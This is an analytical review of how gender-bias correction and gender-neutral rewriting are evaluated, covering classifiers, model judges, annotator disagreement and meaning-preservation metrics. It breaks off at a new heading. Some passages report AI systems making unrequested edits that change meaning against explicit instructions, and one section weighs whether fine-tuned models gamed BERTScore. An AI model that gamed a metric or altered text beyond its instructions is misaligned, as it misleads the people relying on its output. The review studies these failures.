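Some classifiers only decide whether a text marks anyone's gender. Piergentili (2026), in *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, describes one for Italian. Large collections of gender-neutral Italian hardly exist, so GPT-3.5 wrote the training examples. It started from the masculine, feminine and neutral forms of phrases such as "the neighbours" and wrote a sentence for each form. It then rewrote the sentences to make them more varied, but about 40% of a sample of the rewritten sentences had errors in the gender forms.

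Despite the noisy data, the classifier was right about 90% of the time on translations from DeepL and 87% on translations from Amazon. The best word-overlap method was right about 78% of the time on both. The classifier did better mainly on neutral text, because it didn't need the wording to match a reference.

It works only in Italian, and it doesn't use the source sentence, so it can't assess whether removing gender was appropriate. It also doesn't check for stereotypes, so an insult about women could pass if its wording became gender-neutral.

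### Asking a language model to judge

A model judge needs instructions instead of training data, which makes it easier to use in new languages. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, tested five models on translations from English into Italian, German and Spanish. They wrote four prompts, which differ in what the judge sees and what it has to produce:

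- **Translation only, label only.** The judge labels the sentence gendered or neutral.
- **Translation only, phrases first.** The judge lists every phrase that refers to people, marks each as masculine, feminine or neutral, and then labels the sentence.
- **Source and translation, label only.** The judge chooses between neutral, correctly gendered and wrongly gendered.
- **Source and translation, phrases first.** The judge lists and marks the phrases, checks each one against the source, and then chooses one of those three labels.

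All four prompts include eight worked examples. A sentence counts as neutral only if every phrase about people is neutral, so listing the phrases makes it harder to overlook one.

The main test used human translations. Each of 1,500 English sentences came with a gendered and a neutral version in each language, and half of the English sentences stated someone's gender. GPT-4o was the most accurate judge:

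| Language | Gendered or neutral, simplest prompt | Gendered or neutral, fullest prompt | Three labels, fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 75.2% | 90.7% | 77.4% |
| German | 87.8% | 91.8% | 84.2% |
| Spanish | 79.4% | 95.1% | 80.7% |

Listing phrases first helped mostly by making the judge better at recognizing neutral text. When asked only for a label, the models tended to call everything gendered. Scores in the last column are lower because the judge also has to decide whether the source justifies the gender. This was especially hard in Italian. When a translation added a gender that the English didn't state, GPT-4o labeled it "correctly gendered" about 38% of the time.

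The results on machine translations are more worrying. Piergentili and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,080 Italian translations by GPT-4. Human experts had marked 740 of these as neutral and 340 as gendered. With the prompt that lists phrases but omits the source, GPT-4o had a precision of 81.2% and a recall of 93.8% for neutral text. Those figures imply that it passed about 161 (47%) of the 340 gendered translations as neutral. With the same prompt, it passed only about 10% of comparable gendered translations by humans.

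Nearly half is a high false positive rate, although Piergentili and colleagues describe the judges as producing few false positives here. Labelling every translation neutral would give an F1 of 81.3%, compared with GPT-4o's 87.0%. The judges probably did poorly because GPT-4's translations were meant to be neutral, so the failures included partly neutral sentences, in which one gendered word remained among several neutral ones. A sentence-correction test will produce many such sentences, so accuracy on human translations probably overstates how well the judges would do on that test.

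*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) later reported more encouraging results from comparing judges with human labels on 1,000 model translations. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time overall, with 96% in Spanish, 92% in Italian, and 89% in both German and Greek. Its accuracy on the 1,080 GPT-4 translations works out at about 81%. The difference may depend on how many of the gendered outputs were near misses, so benchmark designers should validate their judge on outputs from the kind of system they plan to test.

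Another problem with using this judge for sentence correction is that the prompts with a source treat the source's gender as correct. The sentence about the lead programmer contains "his", so an unchanged copy would count as correctly gendered under the judge's rules. The prompts without a source avoid this, and Piergentili and colleagues suggest them for rewriting within one language. But with those prompts, the judge would mark John's "his laptop" as gendered. A judge for sentence correction needs separate instructions for deciding whether the gender in the source is a fact or an assumption.

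### When the judge and the writer are related

GPT-4o was judging translations by GPT-4, a model from the same family, which could inflate scores in two ways. GPT-4o might give higher scores to writing that resembles its own, or it might miss the same words that GPT-4 missed. For example, if GPT-4 failed to identify an Italian noun as masculine, GPT-4o might fail to as well. Instructing the judge to be impartial wouldn't prevent this second kind of error, because it doesn't depend on favouritism.

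However, the published results don't suggest that the family connection was the main problem. With the same prompt, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B passed about 54% of GPT-4's gendered translations as neutral. The trained Italian classifier passed about 53%. GPT-4o passed slightly fewer than either, so these translations seem to have been hard for every judge. The classifier isn't a fully independent comparison, because GPT-3.5 wrote its training data.

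A proper test would have two model families write corrections and both judge all of them. Human labels would show whether each judge passes more biased sentences when its own family wrote them. Piergentili and colleagues tested only GPT-4's translations in this part of their study, so their data can't show this. Until someone runs such a test, it would be sensible to use a judge from a different family and check a sample by hand.

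A model judge can also be too strict. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, a model judge gave lower scores than a human evaluator on every criterion. Their scores for gender inclusivity had a correlation of 0.517, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Adding a fixed number of points to the judge's scores would correct its strictness but not this disagreement about which outputs are better.

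### Is bias a yes-or-no property?

Human raters can recognize a stereotype in a sentence that has no gendered pronoun, and they can take irony and context into account. Researchers also validate the other three methods against human ratings. But these ratings only work as a standard if raters agree, and CORGI-PM provides little evidence of how often they do, because its annotators left out the doubtful and contradictory cases.

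A 2026 Italian competition kept its annotators' disagreements. In *GSI:detect at EVALITA 2026*, Comandini, Speranza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,010 short texts from social media and informative websites. Four annotators independently decided whether each text contained a gender stereotype. According to FBK, the Italian research institute that hosts the competition's website, all four were native speakers with postgraduate degrees who were sensitive to gender issues. They still disagreed on 351 texts (35%).

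| Annotators who saw a stereotype | Score | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 302 |
| One | 0.25 | 109 |
| Two | 0.50 | 112 |
| Three | 0.75 | 130 |
| Four | 1 | 357 |

The organizers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. This statistic compares how often pairs of annotators agreed, $P_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.808 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.61$$

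The annotators agreed in about 81% of pairs, but chance alone would have produced about 50%.

A yes-or-no test for bias needs a threshold. If one of the four annotators' votes is enough, 70% of these texts count as biased, but only 35% do if all four have to agree. The same system could therefore score badly or very well depending on the threshold, which many benchmarks set without discussion.

GSI:detect asked systems to predict the score itself. The organizers measured the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and divided it by the variance of the actual scores. They then converted the result so that higher is better:

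$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{MSE}/\text{variance}}$$

A perfect system scores 1, and a system that always predicts 0.5 scores about 0.50. The table shows selected results from Comandini and colleagues, who used GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5, for two of their baselines.

| System | Score | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no worked examples | 0.70 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5, four worked examples | 0.68 | 0.08 |
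| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no worked examples | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 nano, separate prompts for score and type (baseline) | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 nano, one prompt for both (baseline) | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Always 0.5 (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no worked examples, best run | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The winning system used GPT-5 as a judge. In *DIAG-Sapienza at GSI:detect*, Sorokoletova, Musumeci and Nardi (2026) gave the model definitions of a stereotype and its six types, then asked it for one of the five possible scores, a type and a one-sentence explanation. The same team's fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller model of the same kind as BERT, did worse than always answering 0.5. Prompting a large model doesn't guarantee a good judge either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse than always answering 0.5, though another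 run with 35 worked examples raised its score to 0.59.

On the test texts, GPT-5 had an MSE of 0.077 against the four-person score, while a single annotator's yes or no, counted as 1 or 0, would on average have an MSE of about 0.070. The annotator has an advantage because their own vote is a quarter of the score, and a disadvantage because they can't give an answer between 0 and 1. Allowing for both, GPT-5 was roughly as useful as one more opinion, which is good for an automatic judge but not enough to settle the disputed cases.

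Greco, La Quatra and colleagues (2026), in *StereoBusters at GSI:detect*, tried to reproduce the disagreement directly by choosing a separate model and prompt to imitate each annotator, then averaging the four answers. No model had a kappa above 0.57 with any annotator. The panel did better than a single model on the development texts but worse on the test, where its best score without worked examples was 0.57, against 0.63 for the single model. There were only 200 development texts, so the chosen models and prompts may have matched each annotator's choices on those texts more than their general judgement.

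The graded score has a weakness too, because it counts annotators' votes and doesn't measure severity. A mild stereotype that everyone notices gets 1, while a severe one hidden in a joke may get 0.25. Sorokoletova and colleagues blur this difference when they create extra training texts, because they define 0.25 as mild and 1 as explicit or severe in their instructions. To measure severity, the organizers would have had to ask the annotators to rate it.

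A correction test could still use the votes if the same kind of panel judged the source and the output separately. A rewrite that reduces the votes from four to one has improved the sentence even if one person still objects, and an unchanged sentence should show no improvement on average. But the wording of the question would affect the result. FBK's annotators had to mark any text that "reflects or refers to" a gender stereotype, so the CORGI-PM corrections that only add a comment would still count as stereotyped, however good the comment is.

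## How is preserved meaning measured?

A test that checks only for bias is easy to pass because an output can be free of bias and have nothing to do with its source. *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) proposed an Italian challenge with this weakness. It scores rewrites into standard gender-neutral Italian by the percentage of outputs that a trained classifier labels neutral, so a model that answered every item with "It is raining" would get close to full marks.

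Researchers measure preserved meaning by how similar the output is to either the source sentence or an annotator's reference correction. Comparison with the source gives an unchanged sentence a perfect score, so the score means little without a separate check for bias. Comparison with a reference can detect some remaining bias but, like word overlap, it penalizes good corrections that differ from the annotator's.

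### Four automatic measures

Sentence-embedding cosine is the simplest. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(\vec{a}, \vec{b}) = \frac{\vec{a} \cdot \vec{b}}{|\vec{a}|\,|\vec{b}|}$$

The cosine similarity of two sentence vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A corrected sentence can be compared with either its source or a reference. Doyen and Todirascu used references in their French test. Since each sentence becomes a single vector, the score doesn't show which words affected it.

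BERTScore compares sentences word by word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to compare outputs with references. BERT gives every word, or piece of a word, a vector that depends on the words around it. The program then matches each word in the reference, $x_i$, to the most similar word in the output, $\hat{x}_j$, and averages the similarities. It does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages:

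$$R = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \vec{x}_i \cdot \vec{\hat{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|} \sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \vec{x}_i \cdot \vec{\hat{x}}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

All the vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine. Comparing vectors lets different words with similar meanings match. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is meant to avoid this kind of mistake.

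Because BERTScore averages similarity across words, one wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence and hardly affect its score. Suppose an output differs from a nine-word reference only in having "party" instead of "meeting", and that those two words have a similarity of 0.7 while the others match perfectly. The score is 8.7/9, or 0.97. In an 85-word sentence, the same mistake would leave a score above 0.99. The real figures would be a little lower, because changing one word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours.

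BARTScore uses probabilities. BART is a language model that reads one text and generates another, and Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, add up the log probabilities it assigns to the words of text $y$ after reading text $x$:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the words before position $t$. If a two-word output gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its score is log(0.5) + log(0.2), or about −2.3. Scores nearer zero are better. The score can be computed from source to output, which tests faithfulness, or between reference and output, in either direction or as the average of both. In gender rewriting, a faithful but unusual neutral phrase can lose points because the score also depends on the probability BART assigns to the wording.

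Entailment tests are stricter. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A two-way test uses a trained classifier to check whether the source and the output entail each other, and counts the meaning as preserved only if entailment holds in both directions. It should catch the Wikipedia editor's change from "usually" to "often", because what usually happens also happens often, but the reverse isn't always true.

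However, a strict two-way entailment test also rejects the edits this task calls for. If "The engineer forgot his laptop" becomes "The engineer forgot their laptop", the output no longer entails that the engineer is a man. Requiring entailment only from source to output would allow this edit, but it would also allow "The engineer forgot something", which omits the laptop.

### Neutrality and similarity in Italian

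Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, scored neutrality and meaning separately for 12 systems. Their sentences came from mGeNTE, a gender-neutral translation benchmark introduced in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*. The systems rewrote the gendered Italian versions of the 750 entries whose English source doesn't reveal anyone's gender. Each of these entries also has a neutral version, written by professionals, that differs from the gendered one only in how it expresses gender. For example, "Spero di essere stato chiaro" (I hope I was clear, with a masculine form) becomes "Spero di avere espresso con chiarezza" (I hope I expressed clearly).

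Eleven of the twelve systems were general language models. Each received a short and a detailed prompt in both Italian and English, with the same eight worked examples every time. The twelfth, Inclusively, was a small model trained for inclusive rewriting in Italian and took no prompt. GPT-4o judged whether each output was neutral, and BERTScore compared the output with the source. Unless noted, the table gives averages over the four prompts, with BERTScore multiplied by 100.

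| System | Judged neutral | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, best prompt | 89.07% | 93.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.37% | 94.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.37% | 89.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.80% | 92.80 |
| Inclusively | 38.80% | 96.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.43% | 96.70 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.37% | 96.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.40% | 96.97 |
| Minerva 7B | 21.80% | 88.32 |
| Professionals' neutral versions | Not reported | 93.34 |
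| Unchanged sentences | Not reported | 100 |

The smallest Qwen3 model had the highest similarity of any system but made fewer than a quarter of the sentences neutral. Piergentili and colleagues suggest that the small Qwen3 models changed little or nothing, which is surely right. Minerva was about as bad at removing gender, but its similarity was almost nine points lower, so it apparently rewrote the sentences badly. The neutrality score alone would not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

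To decide what counts as a good similarity score, the researchers compared the professionals' neutral versions with the gendered ones. The mean similarity was 0.9334, with a standard deviation of 0.0546. They subtracted the standard deviation from the mean and treated the result, 0.879, as the lower limit of human-level performance.

This limit is too lenient for judging a whole system. The standard deviation describes how much the scores of individual sentences vary, but a system's score is an average over 750 sentences, which varies about 27 times less (the square root of 750). A system that averaged 0.879 would be far below the professionals' average, even though many of their individual sentences score that low.

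Similarity scores should also have an upper limit. The professionals' versions score 6.7 points below an unchanged sentence, although they differ from it only in gender. A system that averages 97 is therefore probably making too few changes, and its higher score isn't evidence that it preserves meaning better. For example, GPT-4.1 made between 73.7% and 75.3% of the sentences neutral with three of its prompts, and its similarity scores were between 95.1 and 95.5. With the short English prompt, it made 89.07% neutral and scored 93.21, which is close to the professionals' average.

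The two axes are therefore less independent than they look. Piergentili and colleagues chose BERTScore partly because their earlier study had found it "rather insensitive" to neutralization, so a low score should indicate some other change in meaning. But a drop of 6.7 points is large when all the systems' averages lie within nine points of one another. Comparing each output's similarity with that of the professional version of the same sentence would be more informative.

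A high average can't establish that the outputs contain no invented material, although Piergentili and colleagues also draw that conclusion from the generally high averages. If 5% of a system's outputs were nonsense and scored 0.60, and the rest scored 0.95, the average would be 0.9325, about the same as the professionals' average. The joint success rate also can't be calculated from the two averages, and the researchers don't report it.

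### Training on the most similar pairs

The researchers then fine-tuned six of the smaller models on 162,778 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences. Language models had partly written these pairs, and the two sentences in a pair didn't always describe the same thing. To test whether this mattered, the researchers also trained each model on only the 81,389 pairs with the highest BERTScore. These averaged 0.970, against 0.904 for the full set, so the discarded half averaged about 0.839.

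Training on all the pairs produced the largest gains in neutrality. Four of the six models scored above 57.2%, the best result from prompting any open model, including the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. But their similarity scores were well below Llama's, and Piergentili and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models often added unrelated content.

Training on the similar half kept BERTScore above the human-level limit, but the gains in neutrality were much smaller, and neutrality fell for two models, LLaMAntino and Phi 4. This isn't surprising, since the sentences in each pair were closer to each other than a professional's neutral version is to its source (0.970 against 0.933). Selecting for similarity removed many bad pairs, but it must also have removed good ones that needed a lot of rewording, so the models learned from examples in which little changed.

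The similar half is also a smaller training set, which could explain some of the difference. Training a third set of models on a random half would have shown how much.

### Did the models learn to game BERTScore?

Piergentili and colleagues suspected that models trained on the similar half had learned features that raise BERTScore without preserving meaning any better. To check, they scored the same outputs against the sources again, this time with BARTScore. They then calculated Pearson's correlation between the two metrics, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which uses only their rank order.

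| Training data | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.814 | 0.907 |
| Most similar half | 0.914 | 0.679 |

Piergentili and colleagues interpret the fall in the rank correlation, from 0.907 to 0.679, as a sign that the models had learned to game BERTScore. A simpler explanation is that most of the outputs had nearly the same score, so tiny differences between the metrics were enough to change the order. They themselves note that the scores were more tightly clustered, towards the high end.

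We can estimate how much clustering this would take. Suppose each metric measures an output's true similarity plus some random error, and the errors are independent and equally large. The correlation between the metrics is then:

$$r = \frac{V}{V + E}$$

$V$ is the variance of true similarity across the outputs and $E$ is the variance of the error. $V$ is about 9.8 times $E$ at a correlation of 0.907 and about 2.1 times $E$ at 0.679, although the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. If $E$ stayed the same, $V$ would have to fall by a factor of 4.6 to produce the lower correlation, which means the standard deviation would fall by slightly more than half. A fall of that size is plausible for models trained on the more uniform half of the data.

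Clustering alone would normally lower Pearson's correlation too, but here it rose. A few very bad outputs can keep it high. Suppose 95 of 100 outputs form a tight cluster in which the two metrics agree only by chance, and both metrics place the other five 15 standard deviations below the cluster. Pearson's correlation would be about 0.91, because the five bad outputs dominate it, while Spearman's would be only about 0.14. A high Pearson's correlation and a low Spearman's correlation can therefore occur without any gaming.

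Other details make gaming less likely. The models never received BERTScore as a training signal, only sentence pairs selected partly by BERTScore. Their outputs also had high BARTScores, which gaming BERTScore would probably not produce. Some gaming is still possible, but the clustering explanation fits the evidence better.

An easy check would be to take the outputs of the models trained on all pairs, keep only those within the same narrow range of scores, and recalculate the rank correlation. If the correlation also fell to around 0.68, clustering would be enough to explain the result. Human ratings of the outputs on which the metrics disagree would be an even better check.

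Filtering training data by similarity can teach a model to leave gendered words unchanged. Adding a second similarity metric does little to detect this, because an unchanged sentence scores high on both metrics.

### Gender that should have stayed

A measure that mostly ignores gender wording also can't detect when a correction has removed a fact about someone's gender. If "the actress thanked her husband" becomes "the actor thanked their spouse", the sentence no longer gives either person's gender. BERTScore would stay high because the replacement words are similar to the originals, and the neutrality judge would count the harmful edit as a success.

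Word-overlap scores have much the same problem. *MuLER* (2023) compares pairs of Winogender sentences that differ only in gender, treating one as the output and the other as the reference. These pairs get a BLEU score of 0.8 out of 1. *MuLER* also scores the gendered words separately, and there the pairs get the maximum error. A correction benchmark could similarly list the gender facts in each source sentence and check whether the correction preserves them.

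mGeNTE already has material for such a test. In its other 750 entries, the English source makes someone's gender clear. One is addressed to a "Mr Schreyer", and its neutral Italian version drops the "signor". A rewriting system should leave such a sentence alone, so these entries could serve as controls. Neither Piergentili and colleagues nor Frenda and colleagues include them in their rewriting tests, so a system that neutralizes everything loses nothing.

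Using only the other half doesn't completely avoid the problem, because the benchmark's labels for whether gender is known are based on the English sentences, which the rewriting systems aren't given. For example, "I hope that I am clear" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, so the masculine "stato" in the translation "Spero di essere stato chiaro" is an unsupported assumption. But "stato" ordinarily indicates that the speaker is a man, and someone who had only the Italian sentence could reasonably treat that as a fact.

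### What to ask human raters

People can recognize a lost fact that a similarity score misses, but only if they are told to count it as a loss. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, by You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, has the most explicit published question about meaning. They looked for neurons (individual units in a model's network) that were more active for feminine, masculine or neutral text. They then had the model rewrite sentences in one of these forms with the neurons linked to the other two switched off.

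The intervention had little effect on word counts. For Qwen 2.5 on the larger of the two datasets, the share of neutral terms in neutral rewrites rose from 14.19% to 14.42%, and for Llama 3.1 it fell slightly. These automatic counts don't measure meaning, so the evidence on meaning comes from two graduate students, who each judged 200 outputs with the intervention and 200 without it, not knowing which were which.

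The study's yes-or-no question about meaning comes with a very permissive worked example. In one sentence, a seminar inspires a woman and gives her the confidence to move forward. In the other, she feels motivated after a "woman-to-woman seminar". Under the guidelines, the meaning counts as preserved because both sentences describe a positive effect. But only the second mentions that the seminar was by and for women, which seems a strange detail to ignore in a study of gender rewriting.

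| Share of "yes" answers | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea preserved, no intervention | 98.0% | 93.4% | 95.5% |
| Idea preserved, with intervention | 100.0% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Only the target gender, no intervention | 85.4% | 86.9% | 98.5% |
| Only the target gender, with intervention | 99.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The 85.9% agreement on meaning is only the share of cases in which Annotator 2 answered "yes", because Annotator 1 always did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance, is therefore exactly 0.

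You et al. describe the loss of meaning as minor, averaging 2.75 points, and dependent on the annotator. But for Annotator 2, the share of outputs that changed the idea more than doubled, from 6.6% to 14.1%.

The annotators' answers also lead to different conclusions about joint success, the share of outputs that kept the idea and expressed only the target gender. According to Annotator 1, it rose from at most 85.4% without the intervention to 99.0% with it. According to Annotator 2, it was between 80.3% and 86.9% without the intervention and between 80.3% and 85.9% with it, so it may not have improved. The researchers have the individual answers and could calculate the exact figures.

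Some of their published examples support the stricter annotator. Asked for a masculine version of "The chairwoman announced her decision to the board members", the model with the intervention wrote "The man communicated his decision to the board", which omits that he chairs the board. In another example, a fireman carries a child, referred to as "him", to safety, and the feminine version has a woman firefighter rescuing a girl. The guidelines on gender require changing the child's gender too, because an output may express only the target gender, even for other people in the sentence.

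Researchers who use a rating scale must still decide how much change is acceptable. *It's How You Ask* (2026) had three annotators rate, from 1 to 5, whether 60 rewritten prompts still requested the same thing as the originals. It counted a rating of 3, "somewhat similar", as broadly preserving the task. Agreement among the annotators was 0.450 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is low for prompts such as job applications and resignation letters, whose purpose is usually obvious.

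It also helps to score meaning separately from fluency. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's counter-narratives at LT-EDI scored about 85% for both politeness and coherence with the context, but only 65% for quality, which covers both fluency and meaning. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan suggest that some outputs had drifted in meaning. Others ran words together, as in "exhibitimpulsivenessandheedcaution", and the combined score doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

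*Towards AI-Assisted Inclusive Language Writing in Italian Formal Communications* (Greco, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025), the work behind Inclusively, probably has the best of these human evaluations for sentence correction. It covers inclusive language in general, including age, race and disability. Six experts assessed each of four models on 100 sentences. They could call a correction "correct" only if it fixed every non-inclusive expression, was grammatical and kept the original meaning, so the evaluation directly measures joint success. The two best models were correct 73% of the time, and another 13% of their outputs fixed all the wording but changed the meaning. Agreement between the experts was good (Fleiss' kappa of 0.702). The four models' BLEU scores were all between 80.3 and 81.1, too close to show which model was best.

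Even these experts defined preserved meaning loosely. Their guidelines allow a writer to leave out the person doing something, so "The professor can prepare the lesson" may become "It is possible to prepare the lesson." The new sentence is neutral but omits who can prepare the lesson, which could matter in a university regulation. Fewer than 73% of the corrections might have passed under a stricter standard. Raters could record such losses by judging separately whether the output adds information, drops information, or changes anyone's stated gender.

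## When does removing bias change what a sentence says?

Some losses of meaning are mistakes, but others are unavoidable when removing bias. Wu and colleagues define the task in the 2025 Chinese competition as mitigating or removing the gender bias in a sentence "while preserving the original semantics". Whether this is possible depends on where the bias is.

Negating a sentence is a simple way to test whether removing its bias would change what it says. Linguists use negation to identify presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted, because these usually survive it. "A lead programmer doesn't usually spend his career in obscurity" denies the original claim but still assumes that lead programmers are men. That assumption is separate from the claim, so an editor can remove it without changing the claim. In "Women can't park", the bias is the claim itself, so the negation, "Women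 can park", no longer contains it, and removing the bias would change what the sentence says.

When the bias is only in how a sentence refers to someone, a neutral form usually doesn't change the claim. The main exception is when gender tells two people apart. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, discuss "She gave him her umbrella". Its fully neutral version, "They gave them their umbrella", no longer shows whose umbrella it was. In another of their examples, "He plays piano while she watches tv", making both pronouns neutral would make it seem that the same people are doing both.

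Removing a stereotyped description always removes some meaning, though sometimes very little. In CORGI-PM, a narrator who is "naughty like a boy" becomes just naughty. Elsewhere, some sand dunes are no longer compared to a serene maiden. A harder case is a sentence telling someone that, however strong she is, she is still a woman. Zhang and colleagues' annotators replaced the stereotype with what it seemed to imply, that she has moments of weakness too. This probably keeps the writer's point, but the annotators had to guess it, since the writer could also have meant that she still wanted a family.

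When a sentence asserts a biased belief, removing the bias may remove the sentence's whole meaning. An editor can delete "Women can't park", deny it or replace it with a remark about drivers in general, but none of these edits keeps what the writer said.

### What the corrections changed

Zhang and colleagues published ten corrections as examples, and several change what the sentence says even though the annotators had instructions to avoid this. The examples aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how common such changes are in the corpus. The table below includes three of them. The other two rows come from Doyen and Todirascu's French test and from *GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024), a set of English translations from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian with feminine, masculine and neutral versions.

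| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factual gender lost | The team is all men in STEM | The team is all students in STEM |
| Description turned into a norm | Some women define themselves in a submissive way | Women should not define themselves in that way |
| Opinion added | The world then belonged to the men | The same words, plus a comment that the world should belong to everyone |
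| Group put in place of its members | The protesters | The protest |
| Unrelated edit | I believe that they have been very successful | They have been very successful |

The correction about the team deletes the fact that all its members are men, which a reader worried about the shortage of women in engineering would want to know. It also adds the claim that they are students, although the Chinese word for a "STEM man" (理工男) can also describe a working engineer. The original sentence did merit editing, because the word is a slang label with a stereotype attached. But "Everyone on the team has a technical background, and all of them are men" would have removed the label and still told the reader that the members are men.

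Two other published corrections remove gender in the same way. One original sentence says that a woman who could carry off golden high heels "at that time" must have been very modern, and the correction changes "woman" to "person". The original is about women's fashion in a particular period, and the correction is vaguer about both the fashion and the period. In the other original sentence, Wang admires Li as a fine young man, and the correction calls Li a fine young person.

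The sentence about how some women define themselves changes more than any other. Its writer finds it frightening and hateful that some women see themselves this way without objecting or resisting. The correction replaces this report about some women with an instruction that no woman should see herself this way. Neither implies the other, since someone could accept that such women exist and think they are entitled to their view, or accept the instruction and doubt that any woman needs it. The correction also removes the writer's disgust, which may have been its purpose, since the disgust was partly directed at the women themselves.

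The added comments can be forceful. One responds to an exclamation about the support behind every man who chases his dreams. According to the comment, the sentiment is wrong because it fixes the division of labour at home and takes away women's right to work, and people should despise it. In Chinese, this comment is longer than the sentence it corrects. A system trained on such examples learns to argue with the writer as well as to edit.

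### Edits that have nothing to do with bias

The unrelated edit in the table comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from the early years of ChatGPT. Rarrick and colleagues told it to change gendered pronouns to singular "they" and to modify nothing else. Without worked examples, it got between 95% and 97% of the sentences exactly right, depending on the original language. The researchers sorted its 169 errors:

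| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Unrelated changes to the wording | 73 |
| Answering "None", as if nothing needed changing | 41 |
| Wrong pronoun form, including "themselves" for "them" | 36 |
| Wrong verb agreement | 13 |
| Commas and other small corrections | 6 |

Some of the unrelated changes are harmless, such as "older than me" for "older than I". But dropping "I believe" presents an opinion as fact, and changing "Jim" to "they" in another sentence makes it unclear who kept his temper. With five worked examples in the prompt, unrelated changes fell to 56, according to the counts for each language. Two of the printed totals don't match those counts, so the improvement is only approximate.

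GPT-4 also made many extra changes when the task was looser. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, had it neutralize 200 biased Wikipedia passages and compared its edits with those of Wikipedia's editors. Not counting common words like "the", it changed an average of 13.9 words per passage, while the editors changed 3.8. It removed 79% of the words that the editors removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words that it took out.

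Telling GPT-4 to edit only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of two prompts, this instruction raised the second figure from 37% to 47%, but the share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made fell from 77% to 67%. GPT-4 therefore left more bias in place, at least by the editors' standard.

A rewrite can change more words without losing more information. Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked 147 people whether each rewrite had removed information, apart from changes that made it more neutral. The answer was yes in 40% of ratings for the human edits and in 41% or 42% for GPT-4's, depending on the prompt. Many of GPT-4's extra edits concerned grammar and style, which could explain why it changed so much without seeming to lose more. The 40% rate for human edits also suggests that a human correction can't be treated as a perfect record of the original meaning.

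There is newer evidence of unrequested changes, but it comes from essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. In some prompts, they asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When correcting the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason, and dropped "perhaps".

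Across the essays, the models' revisions differed more from the first drafts than the students' own revisions did. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with sentence embeddings, which reflect style as well as meaning. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay. This feedback could cover the essay's claims and reasoning, so it could have led the models to change the content even when the prompt mentioned only grammar. The models were also the companies' smaller ones. The study shows that models newer than GPT-3.5 still make unrequested changes of meaning, but not how often a current model would make them when correcting one sentence.

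Unnecessary edits also make real changes of meaning harder to catch. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted a single change of modality, frequency or precision in scientific texts on 80 topics. Replacing "usually" with "often" would be a change of this kind. Four model judges assessed the changed sentence on its own and, word for word, inside a broader rewrite. The broader rewrite raised the rate of false approval by 23 to 60 percentage points. A short checklist of the text's commitments lowered it by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the comparisons met all the conditions Kaliutau set in advance, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the direction was the same for every judge.

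A correction test should therefore count needless edits, even when each one looks harmless. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), which describes a tool for finding and rewriting biased text, scores avoidance of needless edits separately from fidelity to the source. Its test set includes 175 texts without bias.

### Sentences that report bias

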